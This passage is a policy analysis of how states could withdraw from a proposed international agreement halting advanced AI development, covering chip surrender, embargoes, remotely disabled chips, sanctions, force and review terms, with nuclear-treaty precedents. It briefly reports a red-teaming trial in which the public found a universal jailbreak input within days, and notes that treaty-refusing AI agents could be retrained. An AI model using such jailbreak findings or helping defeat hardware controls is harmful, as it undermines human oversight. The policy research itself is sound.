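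Read literally, the MIRI draft also requires that a departing state be unable to deploy any system above the training threshold. Removing the state's hardware could not ensure this, because some published models above the threshold run on a single server, well under the limit for a monitored cluster. The requirement can sensibly apply only to new systems, and the draft should explicitly limit it to them.

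Research results are also hard to take back. Under the draft, members would have to make certain sensitive research available to the agency's Research Controls division, where every member has a representative. They would also report accidental discoveries of forbidden techniques. A departing state's representative might therefore know about dangerous methods found in other countries, even after returning the documents. The division could reduce the risk by showing representatives only what they need to classify a project, though smaller members might resent that.

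A departing state would also keep what it had learned about its rivals. The agency would pass everything it received, including chip registers and inspection results, to the United States and China, so if either left, it would still have detailed knowledge of the other's data centres. A lasting duty of confidentiality would be easy to include and would at least prohibit publication and sharing with non-parties, but no one could prevent the former member from using the information for its own purposes.

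Know-how is the hardest thing to recover after a state leaves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. During membership, the agency could interview these people and track where they worked. That would stop when their country left, unless the agreement gave inspectors a right to continue.

The nuclear black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan shows how widely expertise can spread. The IAEA found that much of his network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and easy to pass on. Governments can respond by giving experts other work. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Members of an AI agreement could similarly offer posts abroad to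 researchers from a departing country, though that country's government might not let them leave.

### Whether a departing state would comply

One objection to requiring a departing state to hand over its chips is that the promise will not stop a government determined to build forbidden AI. Goldschmidt answers the same objection to permanent nuclear safeguards. He argues that other governments cannot treat every departing state as an outlaw, because withdrawal is a legal right and some departures may be legitimate. Breaking a safeguards agreement still in force, however, would be a plain violation and would give the Security Council a legal basis to act. A state would hesitate to leave the NPT and break another agreement at the same time. If it kept to the safeguards agreement, it would have to build new plants outside safeguards, which would take time and give others a chance to respond.

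A formal finding that North Korea was in breach brought no penalty for years, so its case gives little support to the claim that a clear violation speeds up the response. Ford makes the more modest claim that continued monitoring would give governments time to overcome their disagreements, but that holds only if the inspectors are still in the country.

The duty to surrender or disable chips would be more useful to an AI agreement during the notice period than after it. The MIRI draft sets no timetable within its 12-month notice period, so a state could spend eleven months discussing how to transport its chips, then refuse to hand them over a month before its obligations ended. Scher and colleagues suggest bringing chips under monitoring in stages when the agreement starts, beginning with the largest data centres. A similar schedule could apply to withdrawal. A state would switch off its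 largest clusters under inspection when it gave notice, and surrender or disable them within three months.

If a state with 100,000 H100s refuses to surrender its chips at the three-month deadline but respects the training cap until it leaves, the others have about 15 months to respond: the remaining nine months plus the 174 days a large training run would take. Without the staged schedule, they might learn of its intentions only when it left, and would have just the 174 days. The state might instead ignore the cap and start training immediately. The others would still have 174 days, and the state would be openly in breach from the start.

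Fulfilling the duty could also be a condition of leaving. The MIRI draft requires a state to cooperate during the notice period but does not make withdrawal depend on that cooperation. A state that kept its chips could claim that its membership had ended after 12 months and that it owed compensation at most. Drafters could instead provide that withdrawal takes effect only when the agency certifies that the clusters are gone. A state that kept its clusters would then remain a member, and every forbidden training run would be a breach. The certificate should be issued automatically after a fixed time unless inspectors identify specific missing chips, so that rivals cannot block the withdrawal of a state that has complied.

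A duty to give up its chips would be hard on a government that wanted to leave for a good reason. Ford argues that it would be wrong to deny the NPT's exit right to a democracy that faced invasion after its allies had abandoned it. A member of an AI agreement that discovered a rival's secret project would be in a comparable position, and the duty would give it one more reason to claim a material breach instead of giving notice of withdrawal.

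Holding a departing state's chips in custody is preferable to destroying them. The state could move its chips to a neutral country, switched off and under seal, and get them back if inspectors confirmed within a set time that another member was cheating or that a non-party was close to overtaking it. Few countries could hold a great power's chips against its will, and moving them would take months. Permanently disabling the chips on the spot would be quicker and safer for the other members, but a government that expected to lose its chips for good might never give notice.

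## Penalties and physical controls that make leaving costly

A former member that has given up its chips may try to buy or make new ones, and one that kept its chips can start training. The other members could cut off its supplies, disable its hardware if they had arranged in advance to control it, or punish it. The MIRI draft relies on supply controls, sanctions and the threat of force. Scher and colleagues describe remote control of hardware as an addition for members that fear withdrawals.

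### Denying chips to non-parties

Under the MIRI draft, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The agency that runs the agreement would normally refuse sales of AI chips to non-parties. Sales to them of any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology would need its approval. Factories have used that technology since about 2011, so the rule covers the processors in phones and laptops. A government thinking of leaving would have to worry about its supply of ordinary electronics as well as its AI industry.

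Few companies could replace the lost supplies. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Governments have also used export controls before. Western countries jointly restricted semiconductor sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War, and the United States has recently restricted AI chip sales to dozens of countries.

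The embargo would depend on Taiwan, whose status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan stays outside the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. That would be awkward if the United States left, because Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very reluctant to stop supplying the United States.

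An embargo also works slowly. If AI chips last four years, a state that cannot buy more loses a quarter of its stock each year. A state that left with 100,000 H100s and trained for 174 days, as in the earlier example, would lose only about 12 per cent of them by the end of the run. An embargo therefore has little effect on a state unless it gave up its chips during its notice period.

Members could add quicker penalties. The draft would let non-parties keep renting chips in member countries over the internet, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues say members could ban these rentals, along with access to AI models that companies offer online. Members could cut off such access on the day a state left.

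Losing benefits deters a state from leaving only if it was receiving them. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on how states could make credible promises about AI, lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the main obstacles to agreements. If the leading powers promised other members AI services and then delivered little, those members would have less to lose by leaving.

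### Limits on chip production

The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling for a dash after withdrawal. The cap should still allow for the replacement of old chips and a modest expansion for approved uses, but the draft gives no figure.

Suppose a member starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If its stock grows by 5 per cent a year, it has about 110,000 after two years, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 157 days at a third of full speed. If the stock instead doubles every six months, it reaches 1.6 million after two years, and the same run takes about 11 days. Unlike a sanction, a limit on stock growth takes effect before anyone leaves.

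The cap would also harm loyal members, since fewer chips would mean less computing for permitted uses such as medical research. It would not affect existing chip stocks, which favour the United States. The Council makes such decisions by consensus, so either major power could block a limit to keep its own industry growing.

### Hardware that other members can switch off

Scher and colleagues suggest fitting all new AI chips with locks that let the chips keep working only with several members' approval. A chip could check at intervals for a licence carrying those members' digital signatures and stop when the licence ran out. If a member withdrew, the others could shut down its chips by no longer signing licences, without having to reach the building or send a command.

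The interval between renewals determines how much computing a departing state could do on its last licence. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s at a third of full speed could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 86 times the draft's cap. To keep those chips under the cap, the licences would have to expire about every eight hours. Hospitals and businesses in every member country would then depend on other governments signing renewals several times a day.

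Drafters would also have to decide how many members must sign. If every signature were required, China could stop American chips during a dispute about something else. If any two of five signatures were enough, a departing United States might get them from its allies.

With a shut-off switch, chips would run normally until the other side sent a command that permanently disabled them. Scher and colleagues imagine American and Chinese officials agreeing to install such switches in each other's large clusters. The switches would not require constant renewals, but the command would have to reach the chips, and a departing state could first cut its data centres off from outside networks.

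The switches could also be destabilising. A government that secretly disabled its own switches could shut down its rival's clusters and keep running its own. Even if neither side managed that, each might fear in a crisis that the other would act first. A hacker who found a flaw could shut down a country's AI without any government having decided to.

Neither device is ready. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that secure on-chip controls would take another two to five years to develop. They took that range from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, and said they knew of no significant progress since. Scher and colleagues think members could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years if they already knew where the chips were, while the 2024 report allows about four years for new chips to come into use. Together,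 these estimates mean the controls would be in use between late 2028 and late 2032 on retrofitted chips, and between late 2031 and late 2034 on new ones. Less secure versions might take only months.

Those estimates assume an owner that tampers in secret and would suffer major consequences if caught. A state that had openly left would not need to hide its tampering, so its engineers could take chips apart for as long as they liked. Locks that could withstand this would presumably take longer to develop, and no lock would restrict old chips that nobody had retrofitted. If chips last four years and the old stock is an even mix of ages, half of those chips would still work two years after the last unlocked chip left the factory.

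A cruder control, available now, is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training with current methods requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. The draft would let the agency restrict connections so that a cluster could serve users but not train large models. A departing state would have to obtain and install faster equipment before it could train them, which might take weeks or months. That delay would give useful warning but would not be a lasting barrier.

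The draft also lists remote deactivation among the possible tools for inspectors, so that the Executive Council could disable chips whose use nobody could verify. If the Council's consensus rule applied to each deactivation order, the United States or China could block an order against its own chips. Licences avoid this problem because they expire unless the other side renews them.

### Infrastructure in third countries

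Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which would confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. This requires no new technology, since companies already use distant data centres over the internet. It would suit ordinary commercial services, but armies and intelligence agencies would refuse to send secret data abroad.

The country hosting the chips would have to be willing to act against their owner. A small country might seize the chips of another small country, but it would hesitate to seize American ones. The United States and China could instead host some of each other's chips. Each could then seize the other's chips as a penalty for leaving, but could also seize them over an unrelated dispute.

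*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a software control in which states would design their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty. This could make it harder to use the agents for forbidden research during a notice period. It would not stop a lawful withdrawal, because giving notice would not break the treaty, and after withdrawing the government could retrain or replace the agents. The article treats the idea's technical and legal feasibility as unsettled.

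### Sanctions

Under the MIRI draft, members should normally try trade restrictions, economic sanctions, limits on access to assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. Governments have used all of these measures before. They put the most pressure on states that depend on foreign trade and have few powerful allies.

Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They also cite Iran, which accepted limits on its programme in 2015 in return for relief from most of the sanctions the UN Security Council had imposed since 2006. Nine years of pressure may persuade a government to limit a slow uranium programme, but a state with enough chips could finish a forbidden AI model in months.

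The United States and China could veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, and other members might hesitate to impose their own on such large trading partners.

Agreeing on sanctions in advance could make them harder to veto. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran deal let any participant trigger a process that would restore the old sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. A similar rule for AI would make sanctions legally easier to impose, though powerful states could still refuse to apply them.

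### Force against a state that has left

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets members take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Under Article XV, a state remains exposed to these actions after it withdraws.

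The article also restricts the use of force. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and members should use it only as a last resort. The acting state must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and may not seek territory or regime change. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement presents Article XII as part of an effort to avert war by giving states other ways to deal with the danger.

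But a single member could act without prior approval. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself. The member might also act on wrong evidence, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that inspectors later failed to find.

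The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A former member that trained a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP might therefore fall under Article XII, although a military strike on such a project would hardly be proportionate.

### Whether the law would allow it

The legal objection starts from Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. A state that never joined therefore cannot violate the draft's training limits, although Article XII refers to non-parties doing so.

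A former member's position differs somewhat because it once accepted the clause that keeps it exposed to Protective Actions. But that advance consent is a weak basis for an attack, since a state can generally withdraw its consent to foreign military action on its territory, and leaving the agreement would make its objection clear.

The UN Charter is the larger obstacle because it forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, and Article 103 gives it priority over other treaties. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Members of an AI agreement could not agree on another exception and apply it to outsiders.

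In their draft, Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The traditional test, which the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, requires a danger so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. A long training run leaves months to deliberate, and the state conducting it may not intend to attack anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

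The best argument for the draft's position is that waiting until an attack is imminent makes no sense if a finished system could kill everyone before anyone could respond. If leaders became convinced of that, many would probably act regardless of the law, and other governments might excuse them. The argument is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that present law permits a strike.

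The draft's other precedents show that states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes. They include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iraq and Iran were members of the NPT at the time, and no state has attacked North Korea's nuclear facilities since North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how governments would treat a state that had left an AI agreement.

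Scher and colleagues rely on Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea, as a precedent for acting against former members. The resolution shows that leaving a treaty does not protect a state from the Security Council. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, not the NPT, and the resolution did not authorise force. It is a good precedent for Security Council action against a small former member. It gives individual states no right to attack one, and it helps little if the departing state can veto Council resolutions.

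Article XII would have more legal effect among members, who would promise not to treat another member's measured Protective Actions as provocation or to retaliate with sanctions. For non-members, it is mainly a warning. The paper comes close to admitting this when it says that states can take protective actions for their own security regardless of precedent.

A standing Security Council resolution, like the one Goldschmidt proposed for departures from the NPT, would be a sounder basis for penalties. The United States and China would have to agree to it while both still wanted the halt. Either could then veto its repeal, but any permanent member could still veto new enforcement measures unless the resolution made them automatic.

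### Whether a great power would accept the terms

After the draft was published in November 2025, a reader also raised a political objection in the public online discussion, asking what superpower would enable an institution that permanently took away its power. The reader recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, and called the withdrawal terms half-baked. The reader also doubted that leaders could sell the agreement at home, since Americans might see a Chinese proposal as a trick to slow them down.

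The objection overstates how much power the two largest countries would give up, since both would have a veto on the Executive Council and could still leave. The objection is much stronger against the exit terms, because a departing superpower would have to give up its data centres and then face the threat of attack. No great power has accepted comparable terms in an arms control treaty.

A member of the drafting team replied that the team had no special expertise in withdrawal terms, and that the current ones deserved little confidence and would need heavy negotiation. But the member also argued that the agreement assumes leaders who already fear superintelligence. In that world, the member said, outsiders would get no AI chips or would risk having their AI projects disrupted, so refusing to join or leaving would be unattractive.

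The draft makes the same assumption. Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but that leaders would act if they understood the danger. This is a fair answer to the objection that no government would sign the agreement today, but a weaker one on withdrawal, because a later government may not share the fear that led its predecessor to sign. The terms would then have to bind a state that no longer believed in their purpose and might be strong enough to ignore them.

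### Penalties that also deter entry

Penalties can apply to every state outside the agreement or only to states that have joined and left, and the difference matters for recruitment. In the earlier example, a state had an 80 per cent chance of gaining 5 and would otherwise lose 3 by leaving, so joining was worth 3.4 and staying out was worth 0.

Suppose an embargo lowers every non-party's payoff by 4. A state that leaves would then lose 7, so joining is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 7 = 2.6. Staying out is worth −4, so the advantage of joining rises from 3.4 to 6.6. If the penalty applied only to former members, joining would still be worth 2.6, but staying out would be worth 0. The advantage of joining would fall from 3.4 to 2.6, and a more doubtful state would stay out.

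Licence locks, shut-off switches and sites in third countries mostly make membership riskier without making it any worse to stay out, since a state that never joins keeps its chips free of foreign control. Embargoes and the threat of force make staying out worse, which pushes states towards joining. Some may join resentfully and look for a way out, while others may work with fellow outsiders to build their own supply chain.

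| Measure | When it could be ready | Falls on states that never joined | Weighs most on | Weighs least on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip embargo | Now | Yes | Countries that import all their chips | Countries with their own chip industry |
| Production limits | Once inspectors monitor the factories | No | Members still building up stocks | Members with large stocks |
| Licence locks and shut-off switches | About 2028 to 2034 | No | Members that import controlled chips | Members that make chips or hold old ones |
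| Sites in third countries | Now, with time to build | No | Small members | The United States and China |
| Sanctions | Now | If members choose | Small trading states | The United States and China |
| Force | Now | Yes | States without nuclear weapons | Nuclear powers |

Most of these measures work poorly against states that make their own chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Dutch export rules hold that industry back by keeping ASML's most advanced machines from Chinese buyers, but a country already under such restrictions has less to fear from an embargo than one that buys freely. China could also build its own locks, and foreign inspectors would then have to verify that the designs had no hidden way around them.

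A departing state that surrendered its clusters but kept factories able to make 300,000 H100-equivalents a year would have 100,000 new chips after four months, and could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within about ten months of leaving. The duty to give up chipmaking equipment as well as chips is therefore essential against China, though the embargo would have much of the same effect on a country without chip factories.

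The United States is exposed in a different way, because its companies design most of the world's AI chips but have long relied on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. An embargo that both places honoured could hurt it badly over several years. But American firms supply equipment and design software that the Taiwanese factories need, so Washington could threaten to cut off those supplies in return. Neither major power would be easy to punish, and they would probably accept only penalties that each could impose on the other.

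## Fixed terms, review conferences and threats to leave

A member that thinks it would lose too much by leaving may still want better terms. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and pressing for change from inside "voice". One of his examples was Nigeria's railway, which served its customers badly although lorries competed for its freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most demanding critics. Its managers could ignore the lost income because the government covered the losses.

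Hirschman concluded that exit (leaving an organization) and voice (arguing for change within it) affect each other. Managers listen more carefully to a member who could leave, but members who can leave very easily may not bother to argue. An AI agreement would need its members to argue because nobody can set the right limits in advance, and they would have to negotiate each change knowing that some of them could withdraw.

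### American threats to leave

The United States has used notice of withdrawal to bargain several times. In November 1975, it gave the required two years' notice to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. It objected that the ILO condemned some countries without a proper investigation and was too lenient with the Soviet bloc. The other members did not change enough to satisfy Washington, and the United States left in November 1977, which cost the ILO a quarter of its budget. The United States rejoined in February 1980 under President Carter, who said that the members had made employers' and workers' delegates more independent and had begun to investigate human rights abuses in several countries, including the Soviet Union.

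The United States also left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984, after giving a year's notice. It complained of political bias and poor management. UNESCO had a new director-general by the end of 1987, but the United States did not rejoin until 2003. It left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. In July 2025 it announced a third departure, to take effect on 31 December 2026.

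A threat to leave over postal rates worked much better. In October 2018, the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what post offices pay each other for delivering foreign mail. It wanted to charge more for small parcels from countries such as China. In September 2019, about three weeks before the notice would have taken effect, a special congress of the Union agreed to let countries that receive a lot of foreign mail set their own rates, and the United States stayed.

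The postal demand was narrow, and the other members could meet it with a single vote. The complaints about the ILO and UNESCO concerned the politics of whole organisations, which no vote could change within a year or two. Three American cases are weak evidence, however, and few other countries pay a quarter of an organisation's budget.

In a 2019 study, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945, or fewer than three a year. They found that departures spread from one state to others, and that states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members. In later work, they describe leaving as a way of negotiating for change that also harms the state that leaves. A count of departures cannot show how often threats to leave succeed, because a state stays when its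 threat works.

In an AI agreement, a threat to leave would probably work best for a modest request, such as a higher training cap for models that predict protein shapes. But the United States or China could win much larger concessions, because the agreement would achieve little if either left. The other members could reduce this leverage by suspending a state's vote on the agreement's limits once it gave notice of withdrawal. They could still negotiate with that state, but it could not block or approve changes while preparing to leave.

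### Iran and the NPT

Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT since June 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States also bombed nuclear sites during the twelve-day war that followed. While the war was going on, Iran's parliament voted to make the government suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, a report by Hezbollah's broadcaster, Al-Manar. The law set conditions for resuming cooperation, including the safety of nuclear sites and scientists and recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. Iran remained a party to the treaty.

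The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By late October, Iranian legislators had registered ten proposals to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, citing Al Jazeera). On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss leaving the treaty (Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

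Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if military action against it resumed, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026), a Russian state news report. On 4 October, a journalist had asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, whether it meant to use the parliamentary bill to put pressure on the IAEA. He replied only that the debate was very serious and that Iran knew its obligations for as long as it was a member (Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026)).

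As of early December 2026, Iran had not announced a withdrawal from the NPT, so the three-month notice period under Article X had not begun. Baghaei said on 23 November that nobody had told the foreign ministry of a decision to leave, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. The same day, the head of parliament's security committee said that legislators would pass a bill quickly once the state had decided.

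The threats have won Iran few visible gains. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). That month, the United States was still demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium and send its enriched stock abroad, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Rezaei's warning may have helped discourage another attack, but Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said in November that economic pressure had made military action unnecessary.

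Withdrawal would also give Iran little new freedom because, like North Korea in 2003, it has already stopped doing most of what treaty membership was supposed to guarantee. Iran told the IAEA in November that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which relays the Associated Press. Inspectors have not seen the three bombed nuclear sites since the attacks in June 2025. The agency puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, at about 440 kilograms.

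Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and starting to build a bomb could expose Iran to attack before it had a working deterrent (Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم*). A member of an AI agreement would face a similar problem if it threatened to leave while close to frontier capability. The threat might win concessions, but it might also lead rivals to sabotage its data centres before it could use them.

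### The 2026 review conference

NPT members review the treaty every five years, but they last agreed on a full review document in 2010. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each failed over a single regional issue.

The conference of April and May 2026 went through four drafts. The first contained long passages on Iran's undeclared nuclear material and the attacks on its facilities. By the fourth, the negotiators had cut these to one paragraph, bracketed to mark it as disputed, with a line that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". They had also removed every mention of North Korea's nuclear programme. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the fourth draft forward for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid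 Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Each side blamed the other. The American delegate said that he would have accepted the fourth draft and that Iran had held the other members "hostage". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran that the United States insisted on including. On either account, Iran had a say over the text because it was a member, and it would have lost that say by withdrawing.

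The failure left every member's legal obligations in place. The next review conference is due in 2031. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* recounts that the Netherlands and other members proposed holding it in 2030, with preparatory meetings in 2028 and 2029, but found too little support. A treaty that needs unanimity to change its meeting schedule would adapt very slowly to AI, but it has the advantage that a failed conference does not free anyone from the limits.

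### The NPT's first 25 years

The NPT did not always have an unlimited term. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 would have made it permanent, but Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to give up such weapons for good on untested terms. The final text instead provided for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where the members would decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not give them the option of letting the treaty lapse.

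The conference met in New York in April 1995. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension, while Indonesia, Nigeria and several others proposed successive 25-year periods, which would have given them a regular chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. More than 100 members, a clear majority, sponsored the indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May.

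Supporters of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 had to offer something in return. The members agreed to hold stronger reviews every five years and to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, and they adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force. Disagreement over the proposed Middle East zone caused the 2015 review conference to fail.

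The 1995 extension conference gave members without nuclear weapons a strong say in the treaty's future, but only once. Afterwards they could still complain, block consensus documents or threaten to leave, but they no longer had a vote on it. The first draft at the 2026 conference repeated the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely, but the fourth draft omitted it.

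For an AI agreement, the case shows that a fixed term can attract hesitant states without later ending the agreement. It also suggests that smaller members should not accept a permanent extension in exchange for unenforceable promises. South Korea, for instance, could ask for a new vote on extension every few years until it received the AI services the leading powers had promised.

### New START's expiry

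New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, was set to expire after a fixed term even if neither party withdrew. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by no more than five. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and it never gave notice of withdrawal. In September 2025, President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes, and the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference dropped from its draft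 a call for talks on a successor.

A state that wants to leave a fixed-term agreement can therefore wait for it to expire. It need not cite extraordinary events or face the consequences of withdrawing, and nobody can accuse it of having withdrawn. Under the MIRI draft, a state must surrender its large chip clusters only if it withdraws. If drafters added an end date to that agreement and changed nothing else, every member could keep its chips by staying until the last day.

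START expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect 14 months later. In the meantime, American and Russian inspectors had no treaty right to visit the other country's missile bases. This did little harm because neither country could have transformed its arsenal in 14 months. A gap of that length in an AI agreement would leave time for several large training runs.

### Finke's proposal

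Finke starts from an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train an AI model. The cap would rise in steps as members met agreed conditions for relaxing it. Nobody yet knows what those conditions should be, so he would have the members settle them once the cap is in force.

The agreement would last five years. At the start, members would set up an organisation to propose the relaxation conditions and determine when members had met them. The conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw at any time on four months' notice, an option meant mainly for when a non-party was catching up.

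Finke borrows the two stages from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members were not yet sure what cuts to make, so they agreed only to cooperate on research, and binding limits followed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. He reverses the order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Members would accept the limits at once and settle the terms for loosening them later.

He grades seven kinds of condition as low, medium or high on four criteria, which he ranks from most to least important as accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He gives no numerical scores, so the last column of the table adds a rough one, counting the grades as 1, 2 and 3 and weighting the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1.

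| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 19 |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 17 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 21 |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 18 |
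| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | – |

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, ranks highest but is also the hardest to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council. A practical test might require that attackers fail to make an AI system produce harmful output. In one such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an input that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

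A condition that no AI-related incidents occur is easier to check. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and the good behaviour of today's systems is weak evidence of how more powerful ones would behave. A global AI project would let members balance safety against progress without racing, but if the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in place by refusing.

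Finke grades only two parts of the proposal low on accuracy, the time limit and the right to withdraw, and these are the two that would let members leave. The time limit matters only if members fail to agree on better conditions, in which case the agreement ends after five or seven years, whether or not AI has become safer.

The proposal also seems to favour members that want to resume development. The agreement ends unless members extend it, so if an extension needs unanimity, any member can end it by refusing. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members decide on the next phase if unanimity seems too unlikely. That would remove Luxembourg's veto, but China and the United States would presumably insist on keeping theirs.

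A cap can also loosen without any decision, because algorithms could keep improving under it. If they improved threefold each year, the rate cited earlier, then after five years a run at the same cap could do what would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. Members might need to lower the cap to keep its effect constant, but Finke's plan deals only with raising it.

### Reviews under the MIRI draft

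The MIRI draft agreement has no end date, and members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as safety research needs, potentially decades. According to Finke, the halt would end only after a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, with strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project in place.

Members could change the training thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in such changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The two governments on the Executive Council could decide faster than the NPT's 191 members. But smaller members would have little say outside the review conferences, and some might threaten to leave just to be heard.

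If a review failed, the limits would stay as they were. This favours the more cautious of the two powers, since the other could not raise the cap without its consent. The less cautious power would have to accept the cap or withdraw, which would require a year's notice and mean losing its large clusters. Withdrawal is a strong threat because both governments know that the only lawful alternative to the existing cap is the end of the agreement.

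Three years is also a long time between reviews when a member can leave 12 months after giving notice. The draft would work better if any notice of withdrawal triggered a special meeting within weeks, as the American notice to the Universal Postal Union led to a special congress. A member with a modest complaint should be able to call such a meeting without first giving notice.

### The end date as a target

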